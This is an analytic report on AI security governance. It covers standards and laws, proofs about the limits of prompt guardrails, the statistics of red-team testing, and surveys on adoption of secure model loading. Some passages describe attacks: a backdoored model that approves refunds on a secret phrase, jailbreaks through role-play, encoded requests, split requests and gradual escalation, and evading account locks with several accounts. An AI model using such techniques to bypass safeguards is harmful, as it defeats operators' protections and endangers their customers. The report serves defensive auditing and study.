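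| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI, continuously | Yes, for the management system | Risk assessments, statement of applicability, internal audits |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published October 2026 | Organisations that develop or use AI, throughout the life cycle | No | None required |
| RAND's security levels | Research report from 2024 | Developers whose weights are worth stealing, from training onwards | No | Measures in place and results of simulated theft |

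### A tampered third-party model

Suppose the retailer stops renting its model and downloads one from a public repository. An attacker has replaced the file with an altered copy that behaves normally until a customer's message contains a certain phrase, and then approves any refund. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, SAFE-AI and the ETSI standard all apply to this case, each in more detail than the one before.

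| Step | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | SAFE-AI | ETSI standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the model | Have policies on risks from third parties | Review the supplier and establish where the model came from | Carry out due diligence and an AI-specific risk assessment; justify in writing any poorly documented model |
| Check the file | Identify and document controls for third-party components | Explain how the organisation detects tampering, for example with hashes | Developers must publish hashes; operators must have ways to authenticate their assets |
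| Test the model | Evaluate and document security | Explain how the organisation tests against attacks and looks for backdoors | Re-run evaluations on the released model |
| Watch it in use | Monitor pre-trained models as part of regular maintenance | Review changes before they go live; agree that the supplier will report compromises | Log activity; tell users before updating the model |

A retailer could follow every entry in the NIST column and still install the altered file, because it can write a policy, list its controls and monitor the model without comparing the file with the original. The entries in the other two columns lead towards comparing the two files by their hashes, or digital fingerprints.

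Yet the check is easy to miss in both documents. For a tampered model, Kressel and colleagues list eight controls under the model itself, all about managing the supply chain. Their question about hashes appears under a control outside those eight, on validating inputs. The ETSI standard requires developers to release hashes so that others can verify a model, and it requires operators to have processes to "authenticate" their assets, but it contains no instruction for operators to compare the published hash with that of the file they received before installing it. An auditor should ask for a dated record of the comparison, including where the published hash came from. If the retailer copied it from the same repository as the file, the attacker may have replaced both.

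Even a sound hash comparison shows only that the retailer has the file the builder published. If an attacker altered the model before the builder published it, the hashes will still match. Kressel and colleagues acknowledge the remaining risk that a trusted source may have been compromised without knowing it. Re-running the builder's evaluations, as ETSI requires, would reveal the tampering only if a test happened to include the secret phrase.

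The retailer therefore also needs to limit what a tampered model could do. Another ETSI provision requires least privilege for an AI system's access to other systems. If the assistant can refund at most £50 without staff approval, the attacker gains much less from the phrase.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, or as safety components in regulated products. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must make it resilient to attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the system must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

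The article covers a tampered third-party model, but only in a high-risk system, and a retailer's refund assistant would not normally count as one. The article names the attacks but lets the provider choose the controls. The provider must describe its cybersecurity measures in the system's technical documentation as evidence. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, so the legal assessment may not involve an outside tester. Companies that deploy high-risk systems have lighter duties, including monitoring the system and keeping the logs under their control for at least six months.

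The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the *National Law Review* reported that month. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Providers can use the time to prepare, but the ETSI standard may not be enough. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised for the purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. The ETSI standard lists the AI Act as background reading and has no annex matching its own provisions to Article 15 of the Act. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, wrote a non-binding guide to conformity assessment for use until harmonised standards are approved.

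The Act sets separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, providers must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, carry out adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

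A voluntary EU code of practice, separate from the UK's, partly defines "adequate". Signatories set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. An auditor can then compare the security measures with those attackers, as with RAND's levels. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, so a weak security goal now carries some legal risk.

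### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, relies more on publication. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It must also explain how they use national and international standards, respond to critical safety incidents and manage risks from using their models internally.

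By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. It may remove details to protect trade secrets or its own cybersecurity, but must explain the removals in general terms and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security, so a developer with modest protections could meet the publication duty by describing them accurately. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a large developer follows its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A customer's auditor can use the published framework as a list of claims to check, though most of the evidence will remain with the developer.

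### The cost of more catalogues

A company that followed all these documents would have to address 72 provisions from ETSI, 38 controls from ISO/IEC 42001 and 100 from SAFE-AI, many of them with separate questions for models, data and software. There are other catalogues, including the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. Many of the entries overlap, and answering the same question in four formats leaves engineers less time for attack tests. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*, an account of a discussion about the UK code, presents alignment with the work of NIST and ETSI as a way to avoid this duplication.

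Kressel and colleagues reply that organisations can extend controls they already run. Because SAFE-AI uses the existing federal catalogue, assessors need to change their plans only for the affected controls. NIST takes the same approach with its overlays. It assumes that an organisation already has the SP 800-53 baseline for moderate-impact systems in place, and is asking reviewers whether that assumption is reasonable.

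Of the 11 controls in NIST's outline, five already belong to the moderate baseline and six do not. For a federal agency or a large bank, it is fair to call the extra work a small extension. A start-up that has never implemented the baseline would have much more to do because it would have to build the ordinary controls first, although it needs most of them anyway.

Companies can save more effort by organising their files around evidence instead of documents. For example, the retailer's dated hash comparison answers SAFE-AI's question about tampering and supports ETSI's requirement to authenticate assets. A provider of a high-risk system could use the same record under Article 15. The retailer should make the comparison once for each version it installs and refer to that record wherever an assessor asks for it.

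## What theory says about the limits of testing before release

The ETSI standard requires developers to design AI systems that withstand adversarial attacks, and companies usually try to show this by attacking the system before release. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST and lead author of its catalogue of attacks, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) that no set of defences can be complete. His argument builds on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. NIST now cites Vassilev's argument to support a general recommendation on AI security. The central theorem is sound but does not prove what NIST concludes from it, and ordinary sampling statistics are more useful to an auditor.

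### Gödel's theorem and forbidden prompts

Gödel showed that for any consistent set of axioms that a machine can list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, there are statements the axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Vassilev adapts a version of this result that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs.

Chaitin's version concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text and then stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million random zeros and ones almost always have high complexity because the program has to contain nearly the whole sequence. It may be easy to find a short program for a text but impossible to prove that it is the shortest. *What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) explains that some shorter program may still be running,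 and even a very long wait may not settle whether it would print the text. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarizes Chaitin's theorem as a limit on any formal system's ability to prove the complexity of texts beyond some length.

Vassilev applies this to AI with three definitions:

- Policy (Π): an organisation's rules about which prompts its system must block.
- Forbidden prompts (Γ): all the prompts that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks.
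- Checker (C): a procedure that receives a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p is a proof it can verify.

For every checker C, there is a true statement T about the forbidden prompts that C can never confirm, meaning that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every proof p (Theorem 2).

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts. Anyone can lengthen one by putting a harmless request in front of it, followed by "Ignore this", so there is no longest one.
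2. Choose a number n. For a forbidden prompt x, let T be the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", with length measured in bits.
3. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. T is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
4. Write a search program that goes through longer and longer forbidden prompts and proofs, and gives them to the checker. It prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of T, then stops.
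5. This program is short, because only the number n in it varies, and writing n takes about log₂ n bits. If the rest takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
6. Suppose the search printed a prompt. A program of 10,020 bits would have printed it, although the checker had accepted a proof that every such program is longer than a million bits. That is a contradiction, so the search never stops, and the checker never accepts a proof of T for any forbidden prompt.

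Theorem 3 makes the same claim for real systems, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. Its proof has a gap. If short programs can print every forbidden prompt, T is false for all of them. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker rejects T, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot confirm. The gap matters little for models that can read very long prompts, because forbidden prompts then usually far outnumber short programs and the original argument works.

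In June 2026, NIST concluded from the proof that there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules. In the announcement, Vassilev says there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". NIST therefore wants organisations to replace "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating. Red teams should constantly look for new attack prompts, developers should harden the guardrails against each one, and organisations should prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The proof does not show how to find such a prompt, so defenders can still try to make the search too hard for attackers.

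### What the theorem does not prove

The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that could print a prompt. A filter does not need this length to block or allow the prompt.

A one-line filter can perfectly enforce a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" and allows everything else. Theorem 2 still applies to this policy, because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts and, once n is large enough, no checker can prove that the complexity of any of them exceeds n. The search program in step 4 has to list the forbidden prompts, so the proof as written assumes that a program can recognise them. Vassilev uses "checker" both for guardrails and for the procedure that verifies proofs, which makes it easy to mistake a limit on proof for a limit on filtering.

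An attacker can ask how to build a bomb without using the word "bomb". The policy then fails because its wording does not cover everything it was meant to prevent. Vassilev gives examples of this, including requests disguised as poetry or role-play and forbidden words drawn in keyboard characters. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a historical question, an academic one or a request for attack instructions. These examples support NIST's advice better than the theorem does.

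A system that refuses every prompt is a counterexample to NIST's reading that Theorem 2 proves every system can be broken. This system lets no forbidden prompt through, yet the theorem still applies to it, because the theorem does not require a system to answer any prompts.

### Adding a requirement to be useful

A better theorem would require the system to answer harmless prompts, since nobody would buy a system that refuses everything. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a formal reply to Vassilev, but several other papers include such a requirement.

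*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to NIST's conclusion. In its setup, a filter must accept innocent prompts with high probability. The attacker hides a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which takes a known amount of computation to solve. The model has time to solve it, but a much faster filter does not, and so cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. The result depends on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption and shows that there are models such a filter cannot protect, not that every model is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. Still, many companies put a small filter that uses little computation in front of a large model, and a request in a code that only the large model can read exploits the same imbalance between filter and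 model.

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a defence that rewrites prompts before the model reads them cannot at once leave safe prompts unchanged, make every result safe and be continuous (give similar prompts similar rewrites). If prompts are arranged along a line from safe to unsafe, a continuous defence that leaves every prompt below the danger threshold unchanged must also leave one at the threshold unchanged. The basic theorem therefore guarantees only a borderline failure, and the researchers need further assumptions to show that some clearly unsafe prompts remain unsafe after rewriting. The theorem does not cover a filter that rejects some prompts, because such a filter jumps from passing a prompt to blocking it.

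Perfect safety is sometimes compatible with usefulness. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyse attackers who split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and send them one at a time. The same piece may be innocent in one conversation and complete a harmful set of instructions in another, so a defence that judges each prompt alone must either refuse it in both or risk a failure. Under the paper's assumptions, a defence that keeps a running record of the relevant history can prevent every failure and still answer some harmless requests. However, the record may have to distinguish an exponentially large number of situations, which could make an exact version impractical.

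Sometimes the same answer helps both an attacker and a defender. Someone who asks how a colleague might try to upset them could be a worried victim or a bully looking for ideas. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between a defender and an attacker who can both read the AI's advice. It proves that in a broad class of such games, advice that always lets the defender work out the best strategy also lets the attacker do so, while giving no advice helps neither. The theorem assumes maximum help for the defender, so it doesn't show how much safety a developer could gain by giving somewhat less.

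Together these papers make it plausible that a general-purpose assistant with a filter that uses little compute will have weaknesses that no one has found. Before applying any of the theorems to a particular product, an auditor would have to check that the product meets that theorem's assumptions.

### A limit on certifying programs

AI agents also write and run programs, and a gatekeeper program may have to decide from the code alone whether to allow each one. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a theorem about gatekeepers in which the unprovable statement is about safety itself. The rule is that a program must never perform a forbidden action, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. The gatekeeper may approve a program only on evidence it can check in finite time.

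A program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and open the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Running it for a million steps without incident does not prove that it is safe.

The general proof replaces the number search with an arbitrary program. The combined program is safe if and only if the inner program never stops, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no procedure can confirm this for every program that never stops. Therefore, no finite rulebook can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. Violations are easier to confirm, because anyone who runs an unsafe program for long enough will see it open the safe.

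Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and opens the safe if it finds any. A rulebook that never approves an unsafe program therefore cannot approve this one, so the program searches forever and does no harm. It is possible to determine whether a program is safe within a time limit, but for some programs, a gatekeeper that is always right must do about as much work as running them for the whole period.

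The theorem requires a gatekeeper to approve every safe program, so one that refuses everything does not meet its terms. But a careful gatekeeper can still block every unsafe program and approve many useful ones if it accepts only types of program it can check. The errors the theorem forces on it are refusals of safe programs. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, works this way and rejects some safe programs as a result. The theorem also covers programs rather than English prompts, so it does not repair Vassilev's argument.

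Pérez-Acle's simulations are more directly relevant to testing. Of 2.2 million random programs with between 4 and 24 instructions, about 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but a test of 128 steps missed none. Other programs were written to defeat a particular gatekeeper by obtaining its verdict and then doing the opposite. Against these, seven gatekeepers that answered without running the program to its time limit were wrong at all eight limits tried. A check that does very well on random cases can therefore still fail every time against an opponent who knows how it works.

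### What a clean test shows

An auditor can draw a limited but exact conclusion from a test in which every attack failed. Suppose testers draw n attacks at random from a defined collection and each has the same, independent chance p of success. All n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

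If 300 attacks all fail, testers can rule out a true success rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but they cannot claim that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, all 300 would fail only about 5% of the time, and at higher rates even less often.

Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The table shows the same calculation for tests of different sizes, using the exact upper limit for each.

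| Random attacks, all unsuccessful | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | More than 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 6% |

The right-hand column shows the worst case consistent with the test, and the true rate may be far lower. The formula also implies that if an attacker makes as many attempts as the testers did, a clean test cannot rule out a 95% chance that the attacker succeeds. Testers who want to make a useful claim about 200 attempts therefore need to run thousands of attacks, which usually means automating them.

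The calculation is valid only if the attacks are independent. If testers wrote ten attacks and produced 30 variants of each, the 300 results may contain little more information than ten, for which the upper limit is 26%. Retesting after a repair causes a similar problem. If one of 300 attacks succeeds, the upper limit is about 1.6%. If the developer then trains the model to refuse that attack and runs the same 300 again, the limit does not fall to 1% even if every attack fails. The developer has fitted the repair to the test, so the testers need a fresh sample of attacks.

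### Attackers who choose their attempts

Real attackers do not choose their attacks at random. Suppose only ten attacks in a collection of 10,000 work, and all ten are written in the same rare dialect. A random sample of 300 will miss all ten about 74% of the time. An attacker who has read that filters are weak in rare dialects will start there and may succeed on the first attempt. The test report would accurately describe the average attack in the collection but understate the risk from this attacker.

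Attackers also learn from each reply. In the Crescendo attack, which Vassilev lists among his examples, the attacker starts with a mild request and escalates gradually by referring to the model's own answers. The chance of success changes from one message to the next, so neither 1% nor 87% is accurate. Once an attack works, other people can copy it, and the copied prompt may succeed close to 100% of the time.

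Repeated attempts can also be less dangerous than the formula suggests. If one prompt in 100 always works and the rest never do, sending one randomly chosen prompt 200 times has a 1% chance of succeeding, while the formula gives 87%. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the testers tried many different attacks or repeated a few.

For these reasons, a developer should report random tests and adaptive tests separately. A random test gives an upper limit on the success rate of a named collection of attacks against a named version of the model. In an adaptive test, skilled attackers choose their own methods, so the report should state how many attempts they made, how long they had and what they knew about the defences. No formula converts their failure into an upper limit for all attackers, but it is better evidence about a determined opponent than more random prompts would be.

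### Testing, limits and monitoring

No finite test can prove that a system that accepts free text will withstand every attack, because there are too many possible prompts to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Testers could check every input if the set were small and fixed, for example if the retailer's customers could only press one of twelve buttons and each button always produced the same response.

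The retailer can also enforce some guarantees outside the model. For example, the payment software can enforce the £50 limit on refunds without staff approval. Testers can then check the limit as ordinary code, and it will hold whatever an attacker persuades the model to say, provided the payment software is secure.

Testing before release is still worthwhile, because one successful attack disproves a claim that the attack cannot work, and the developer can fix the weakness before customers are exposed to it. Only experiments and incident records, not the theorems, can show how often attacks succeed in practice.

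NIST's recommendation is therefore good advice, even though Vassilev's theorem does not prove it. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker needs 100 independent attempts on average. If repairs reduce the rate to 0.1%, the average rises to 1,000, which is the kind of increase in attackers' effort that Vassilev wants defenders to aim for. Monitoring can also limit the number of attempts. If the retailer locks an account after 20 suspicious messages, an attacker with a 1% success rate has about an 18% chance of succeeding from that account, compared with 87% for 200 attempts. But an attacker with ten accounts can still make 200 attempts, so the retailer also has to look for accounts that belong to the same person.

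## Adoption in practice: what organisations report and what their code shows

Locking an account after 20 suspicious messages protects a retailer only if someone has installed the lock and it works. A company that has merely written a rule about such locks may still report in a survey that it has the control, and so may a company that has spent a week trying to get round its own lock. Four levels of adoption keep these answers apart:

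- A policy exists. The retailer has a written rule that it will lock suspicious accounts.
- The company has installed the control. Its software counts suspicious messages and locks the account.
- The company has tested the control. A tester sent 21 suspicious messages from a trial account and recorded what happened.
- The results changed a decision. The lock failed the test, so the retailer postponed the release until its engineers had repaired it.

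Most published figures concern the first two levels, and there are almost none for the fourth. (Leading AI developers' adoption of safety frameworks is a separate matter, which outside assessors have examined company by company.)

### Surveys of security practices

In an early survey, *Practices for Engineering Trustworthy Machine Learning Applications*, Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2021) asked teams how far they had adopted 14 practices, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". The practice on application security, which covered attacks on models as well as ordinary penetration testing, had the lowest adoption. Risk assessments and outside audits also ranked low. Teams had done better at establishing responsible-AI values, which takes far fewer resources than defending a model.

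The survey received 103 responses in three months, but only 42 remained after the researchers removed people outside machine-learning teams and those who had answered too few questions. All 42 assessed their own work. The sample is too small to estimate a percentage for the industry, and the survey is now more than five years old. The researchers' explanation remains more relevant than the figures. They suspected that teams saw little practical use in the research on defences, because attackers had broken every defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err.

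The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the share of organisations that say they assess the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. The survey asked whether they "have a process in place to assess the security of AI tools". A company could answer yes whether it sends each supplier a two-page questionnaire or attacks every model for a month. A process can also exist without anyone following it, so the 64% belongs at the first level.

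The World Economic Forum also asked how often these assessments take place, and 40% of all respondents reported periodic reviews and 24% a single assessment. Both answers describe something the organisation does, so they count as self-reported installed controls. They don't show whether the reviewers test anything, since a periodic review could consist of rereading the supplier's certificate once a year.

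### What breached organisations report

Lower figures come from a study of 602 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried it out for IBM, which sells security products. The institute conducted 3,558 interviews in 16 countries and regions about breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) summarises the results, and ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a trade-press analysis, gives more detail.

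| What breached organisations reported | 2025 study | 2026 study | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished AI governance policy | 37% | 32% | Policy |
| A strict approval process for AI deployments | 45% | 38% | Control installed |
| Technology for AI governance | 39% | 33% | Control installed |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% | Control installed |
| Access controls on AI models and data | No comparable figure | 40% | Control installed |
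| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% | Control tested |
| Adversarial testing (red-teaming) | 22% | 25% | Control tested |

The last column gives the highest level that each answer could support. An audit for unapproved AI tests whether staff follow the approval process, but not whether any model is secure. Red-teaming can test a model's security, but the 25% figure does not show how many systems an organisation tested or whether it fixed the flaws it found.

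Even the 25% figure for red-teaming may be too high. IBM (2025) counted the 34% that audited for unapproved AI only among organisations with a policy. If the 2026 figures for individual controls work the same way, the organisations that red-team are a quarter of the 32% with a policy, or about 8% of the whole sample. ComplexDiscovery, however, treats the percentages as shares of all the breached organisations. IBM's base is worth checking before quoting the red-teaming figure, since the two readings differ threefold.

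The apparent decline in policies is also uncertain. The two studies covered different companies, so the fall from 37% to 32% does not mean that any company abandoned its policy. A difference of up to 5.4 percentage points could easily arise by chance even between two random samples of about 600, and these samples were not random. The institute chose participants by judgement and considers its selection biased towards organisations with mature security programmes. That bias would normally make adoption look more common than it is, but the studies included only organisations that had suffered a breach, which may have the opposite effect.

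For the same reasons, the rise in the Forum's survey and the fall in IBM's do not contradict each other. More companies may have introduced some kind of assessment, while fewer had finished a policy among the different group of breached companies that IBM surveyed. Neither survey gives a reliable estimate for companies in general.

### Flagged models in application code

Much of the software that uses AI models is public, so researchers can check some controls without asking anyone. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar of Adelaide University searched this software for models that a security scanner had flagged as dangerous.

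Shared models can be dangerous because some file formats can hold program code as well as the learned numbers, and the code runs as soon as someone loads the model. Hugging Face, a site that hosts more than two million models, displays warnings from several scanners. The researchers took their list of flagged models from one of them, a database run by the security company Protect AI, and searched GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, for each model's exact name.

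| Step | Count |
|---|---|
| Models on Hugging Face that the scanner had flagged by January 2026 | 16,977 |
| Flagged models named in at least one GitHub repository | 3,757 (22.1%) |
| References to them | 21,313, in 5,040 repositories |
| Python files analysed in detail, with test files removed | 1,156, in 817 repositories |
| Places where code loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its flaw | 554 |
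| Of these, places that met the conditions for the flaw | 553 |

For the detailed analysis, the researchers replaced the name of every flagged model with the same marker, traced how it moved through each program, and searched for recurring patterns. In some programs the name went straight to a loading function, and in others it passed through a variable or through functions that the developers had written. Other programs loaded the model only under certain conditions. In the recurring patterns, these conditions determined which model to load or whether the computer already had a copy. None compared a hash or otherwise checked where the model had come from.

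Of the 553 vulnerable places, 533 involved code that could run on loading. In 272 of these, the developer had used a loading function that offered no safeguard, so the fix required a different function or a safer file. In the other 261, the developer had left out or switched off an available safeguard and could have fixed the problem by changing a setting.

These models also spread beyond the code that names them. The researchers found 419 models that other people had made by training flagged ones further, and 1,239 public web applications that referred to a flagged model. The most common flagged model outside testing was a sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. It appeared in 449 repositories and had more than 655,000 downloads. Only four of the 24 models derived from it had moved to a safer file format.

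Nguyen and colleagues' figure of 553 out of 554 shows that developers who loaded a flagged model almost never used a safeguard that would have neutralised the flaw. It is not a failure rate for developers in general, because the study began with models that a scanner had already flagged, looked at five loading frameworks, and left out code that downloaded a model without loading it. Calculating an adoption rate from the 5,040 repositories would also require knowing how many repositories use models from Hugging Face at all.

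The absence of origin checks is not quite certain. The method kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each framework, so it could have missed a check that few projects used. A company might also verify models before they reach its programmers, for example by allowing downloads only from an internal store, and its application code would then contain no check. Finally, a reference to a model in code does not prove that anyone ran the model. The most frequently named model, with 976 references, exists for automated software tests.

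### Settings that sound safe

A developer who turns on the available safeguard may still be less protected than its name suggests. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined five popular frameworks and five model-sharing sites. Most dealt with the risk of hidden code only partly, often by leaving the decision to the user. The researchers then attacked two tools that promoted secure loading, Keras and Skops, and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a malicious model run code of the attacker's choice.

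This work reached the fourth level of adoption, at least among the tools' makers. The Skops maintainers accepted a fix, and the Keras team extended its newer protections to an older file format. But users benefit only when they install the new versions. After Keras released a version with critical security patches, several versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones. Downloads are a rough measure because automated systems account for many of them, but they suggest that many users had not installed the patches.

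Digregorio and colleagues also uploaded their malicious files to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws had become public. Two files in the Skops format received the overall label "Safe", although none of the scanners supported that format. A harmless Keras model received the label "Unsafe" because it contained a type of component that attackers can misuse, and Protect AI's scanner was among those that raised the false alarm. Some of the 16,977 models in the Adelaide study may therefore be harmless, and other dangerous models will be missing from its list.

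The researchers then surveyed users without telling them that the subject was security. They recruited 62 people through social media and direct contact, and analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Each participant saw pairs of short programs that differed in one security setting and rated, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would be running each program.

| | Keras, safe mode off | Keras, safe mode on | PyTorch, restriction off | PyTorch, restriction on |
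|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average comfort | 4.5 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Worried about hidden code | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

The word "safe" in the Keras setting may explain why it reassured people more than the PyTorch setting did, but the two settings also work differently. PyTorch's setting loads only the learned numbers, so users have to get the model's program code separately, which some may have seen as a new risk.

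Digregorio and colleagues interpret the increase in comfort as a sign that users trust such settings too much. Part of the increase is reasonable, because safe mode does block some attacks, and the survey cannot show how much comfort would have been justified. Seeing the two versions together may also have encouraged participants to rate them differently. Cybersecurity specialists were more likely to remain worried. With safe mode on, four of the nine specialists (44%) still feared hidden code, compared with four of the other participants (9%).

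An organisation can report in good faith that it loads models safely and still be wrong. The person who fills in the survey knows that the safe-loading setting is on, but usually has not tested it.

### Reports and measurements compared

| Level | What organisations report | What code and tests show |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 64% have a process for assessing AI tools (World Economic Forum); 32% have a finished AI policy (IBM) | Public code cannot show this |
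| Control installed | 40% have access controls on AI models and data (IBM) | No check of a model's origin in the recurring patterns; 261 places where developers omitted or disabled a safeguard (Nguyen and colleagues) |
| Control tested | 25% red-team, possibly of a smaller base (IBM) | Six new flaws in loading tools promoted as secure (Digregorio and colleagues) |
| Decision changed | No figure | Repairs to the loading tools after researchers reported the flaws (Digregorio and colleagues) |

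The difference between the first two rows doesn't show that companies are lying, because the rows describe different groups. The surveys covered organisations, whereas the GitHub repositories include students' exercises and abandoned experiments as well as maintained products. The controls differ too. A bank could have excellent access controls on its models and never check where the models came from.

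The comparison reveals a weakness in the surveys. Managers answer questions about processes, but programmers decide how to load a model, often by copying a few lines from an example. Unless the software forces a check, the policy has no effect at that point. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to survey companies and then inspect those same companies' code, which neither the surveys nor the code studies did.

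An auditor can compare what a single company reports with what its code shows. Suppose the retailer's head of IT says that the company assesses every AI tool before deployment. The auditor searches the company's code for each place that loads or calls a model and finds twelve models. If the company can produce assessments for only five, its process covers fewer than half of the models it uses, even though it could honestly have answered yes to the Forum's question.

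### Why controls go unused

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations put responsible AI into practice, covering both methods and obstacles. MLOps is the work of building, releasing and running machine-learning systems. Security is only one of the review's subjects, but most of the obstacles apply to it.

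Demands on resources, mainly engineers' time, come up repeatedly. The review cites an analysis of 53,925 open-source repositories by Zampetti and colleagues, who found that developers adopted simple tools for recording experiments much more often than tools for checking a model after release. A recording tool takes little effort to add and is useful the same day, whereas monitoring can require a team to rebuild part of its system and helps only when something goes wrong. The review also cites a study by Foalem and colleagues of 85 projects that already used responsible-AI software, such as tools for protecting privacy. The projects' logs contained many technical measurements but rarely included the privacy settings, so an auditor could not later have established from most of them which settings had been in force.

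Nirujan and colleagues also report a shortage of lightweight auditing tools, and describe monitoring systems that produce so many unhelpful alerts that some teams ignore them or turn them off. A survey would probably not detect that these controls now exist only in written policy. The Adelaide researchers point out that programmers who use ordinary software packages get automatic warnings about known flaws, and can pin the exact version of a package by its hash. Comparable tools for models are missing or immature. The researchers also found that many frameworks rely on the same few functions to download and load models. Warnings and stricter default settings in those functions would protect many developers who have never read a policy.

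Unclear ownership is harder to solve with software. Software engineers, data specialists, lawyers and managers may each assume that someone else is responsible for a requirement. The review also finds that organisations often lack incentives for work with no immediate functional benefit. In IBM's sample, only 19% reported that their governance and security teams coordinated on AI. According to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), IBM warns that a lack of coordination could cause policy conflicts and slower responses to incidents. The question allowed several answers, so the remaining 81% did not necessarily keep the teams apart, but coordination was the least common of the named practices.

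The problem grows when several organisations share a system. For *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues at the United Nations University surveyed 37 people and interviewed others about AI that anyone may use and adapt for the public benefit. They recommend mapping who is responsible for what across the whole chain of suppliers and users, and regard local capacity for evaluation and audit as a precondition for adopting such systems. The study focuses more on openness and public value than on security, and gives no adoption rate for any control. They also found that no AI system has yet gained formal recognition under the standard for digital public goods, although the United Nations has endorsed open AI models as tools for development.

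Lack of skills is the obstacle with the most quoted figure, although the evidence for it is some of the weakest. The World Economic Forum reports that 54% of organisations name insufficient knowledge or skills as a barrier to using AI for cybersecurity, such as detecting fraudulent emails. The figure does not measure how many organisations lack the skills to secure their AI.

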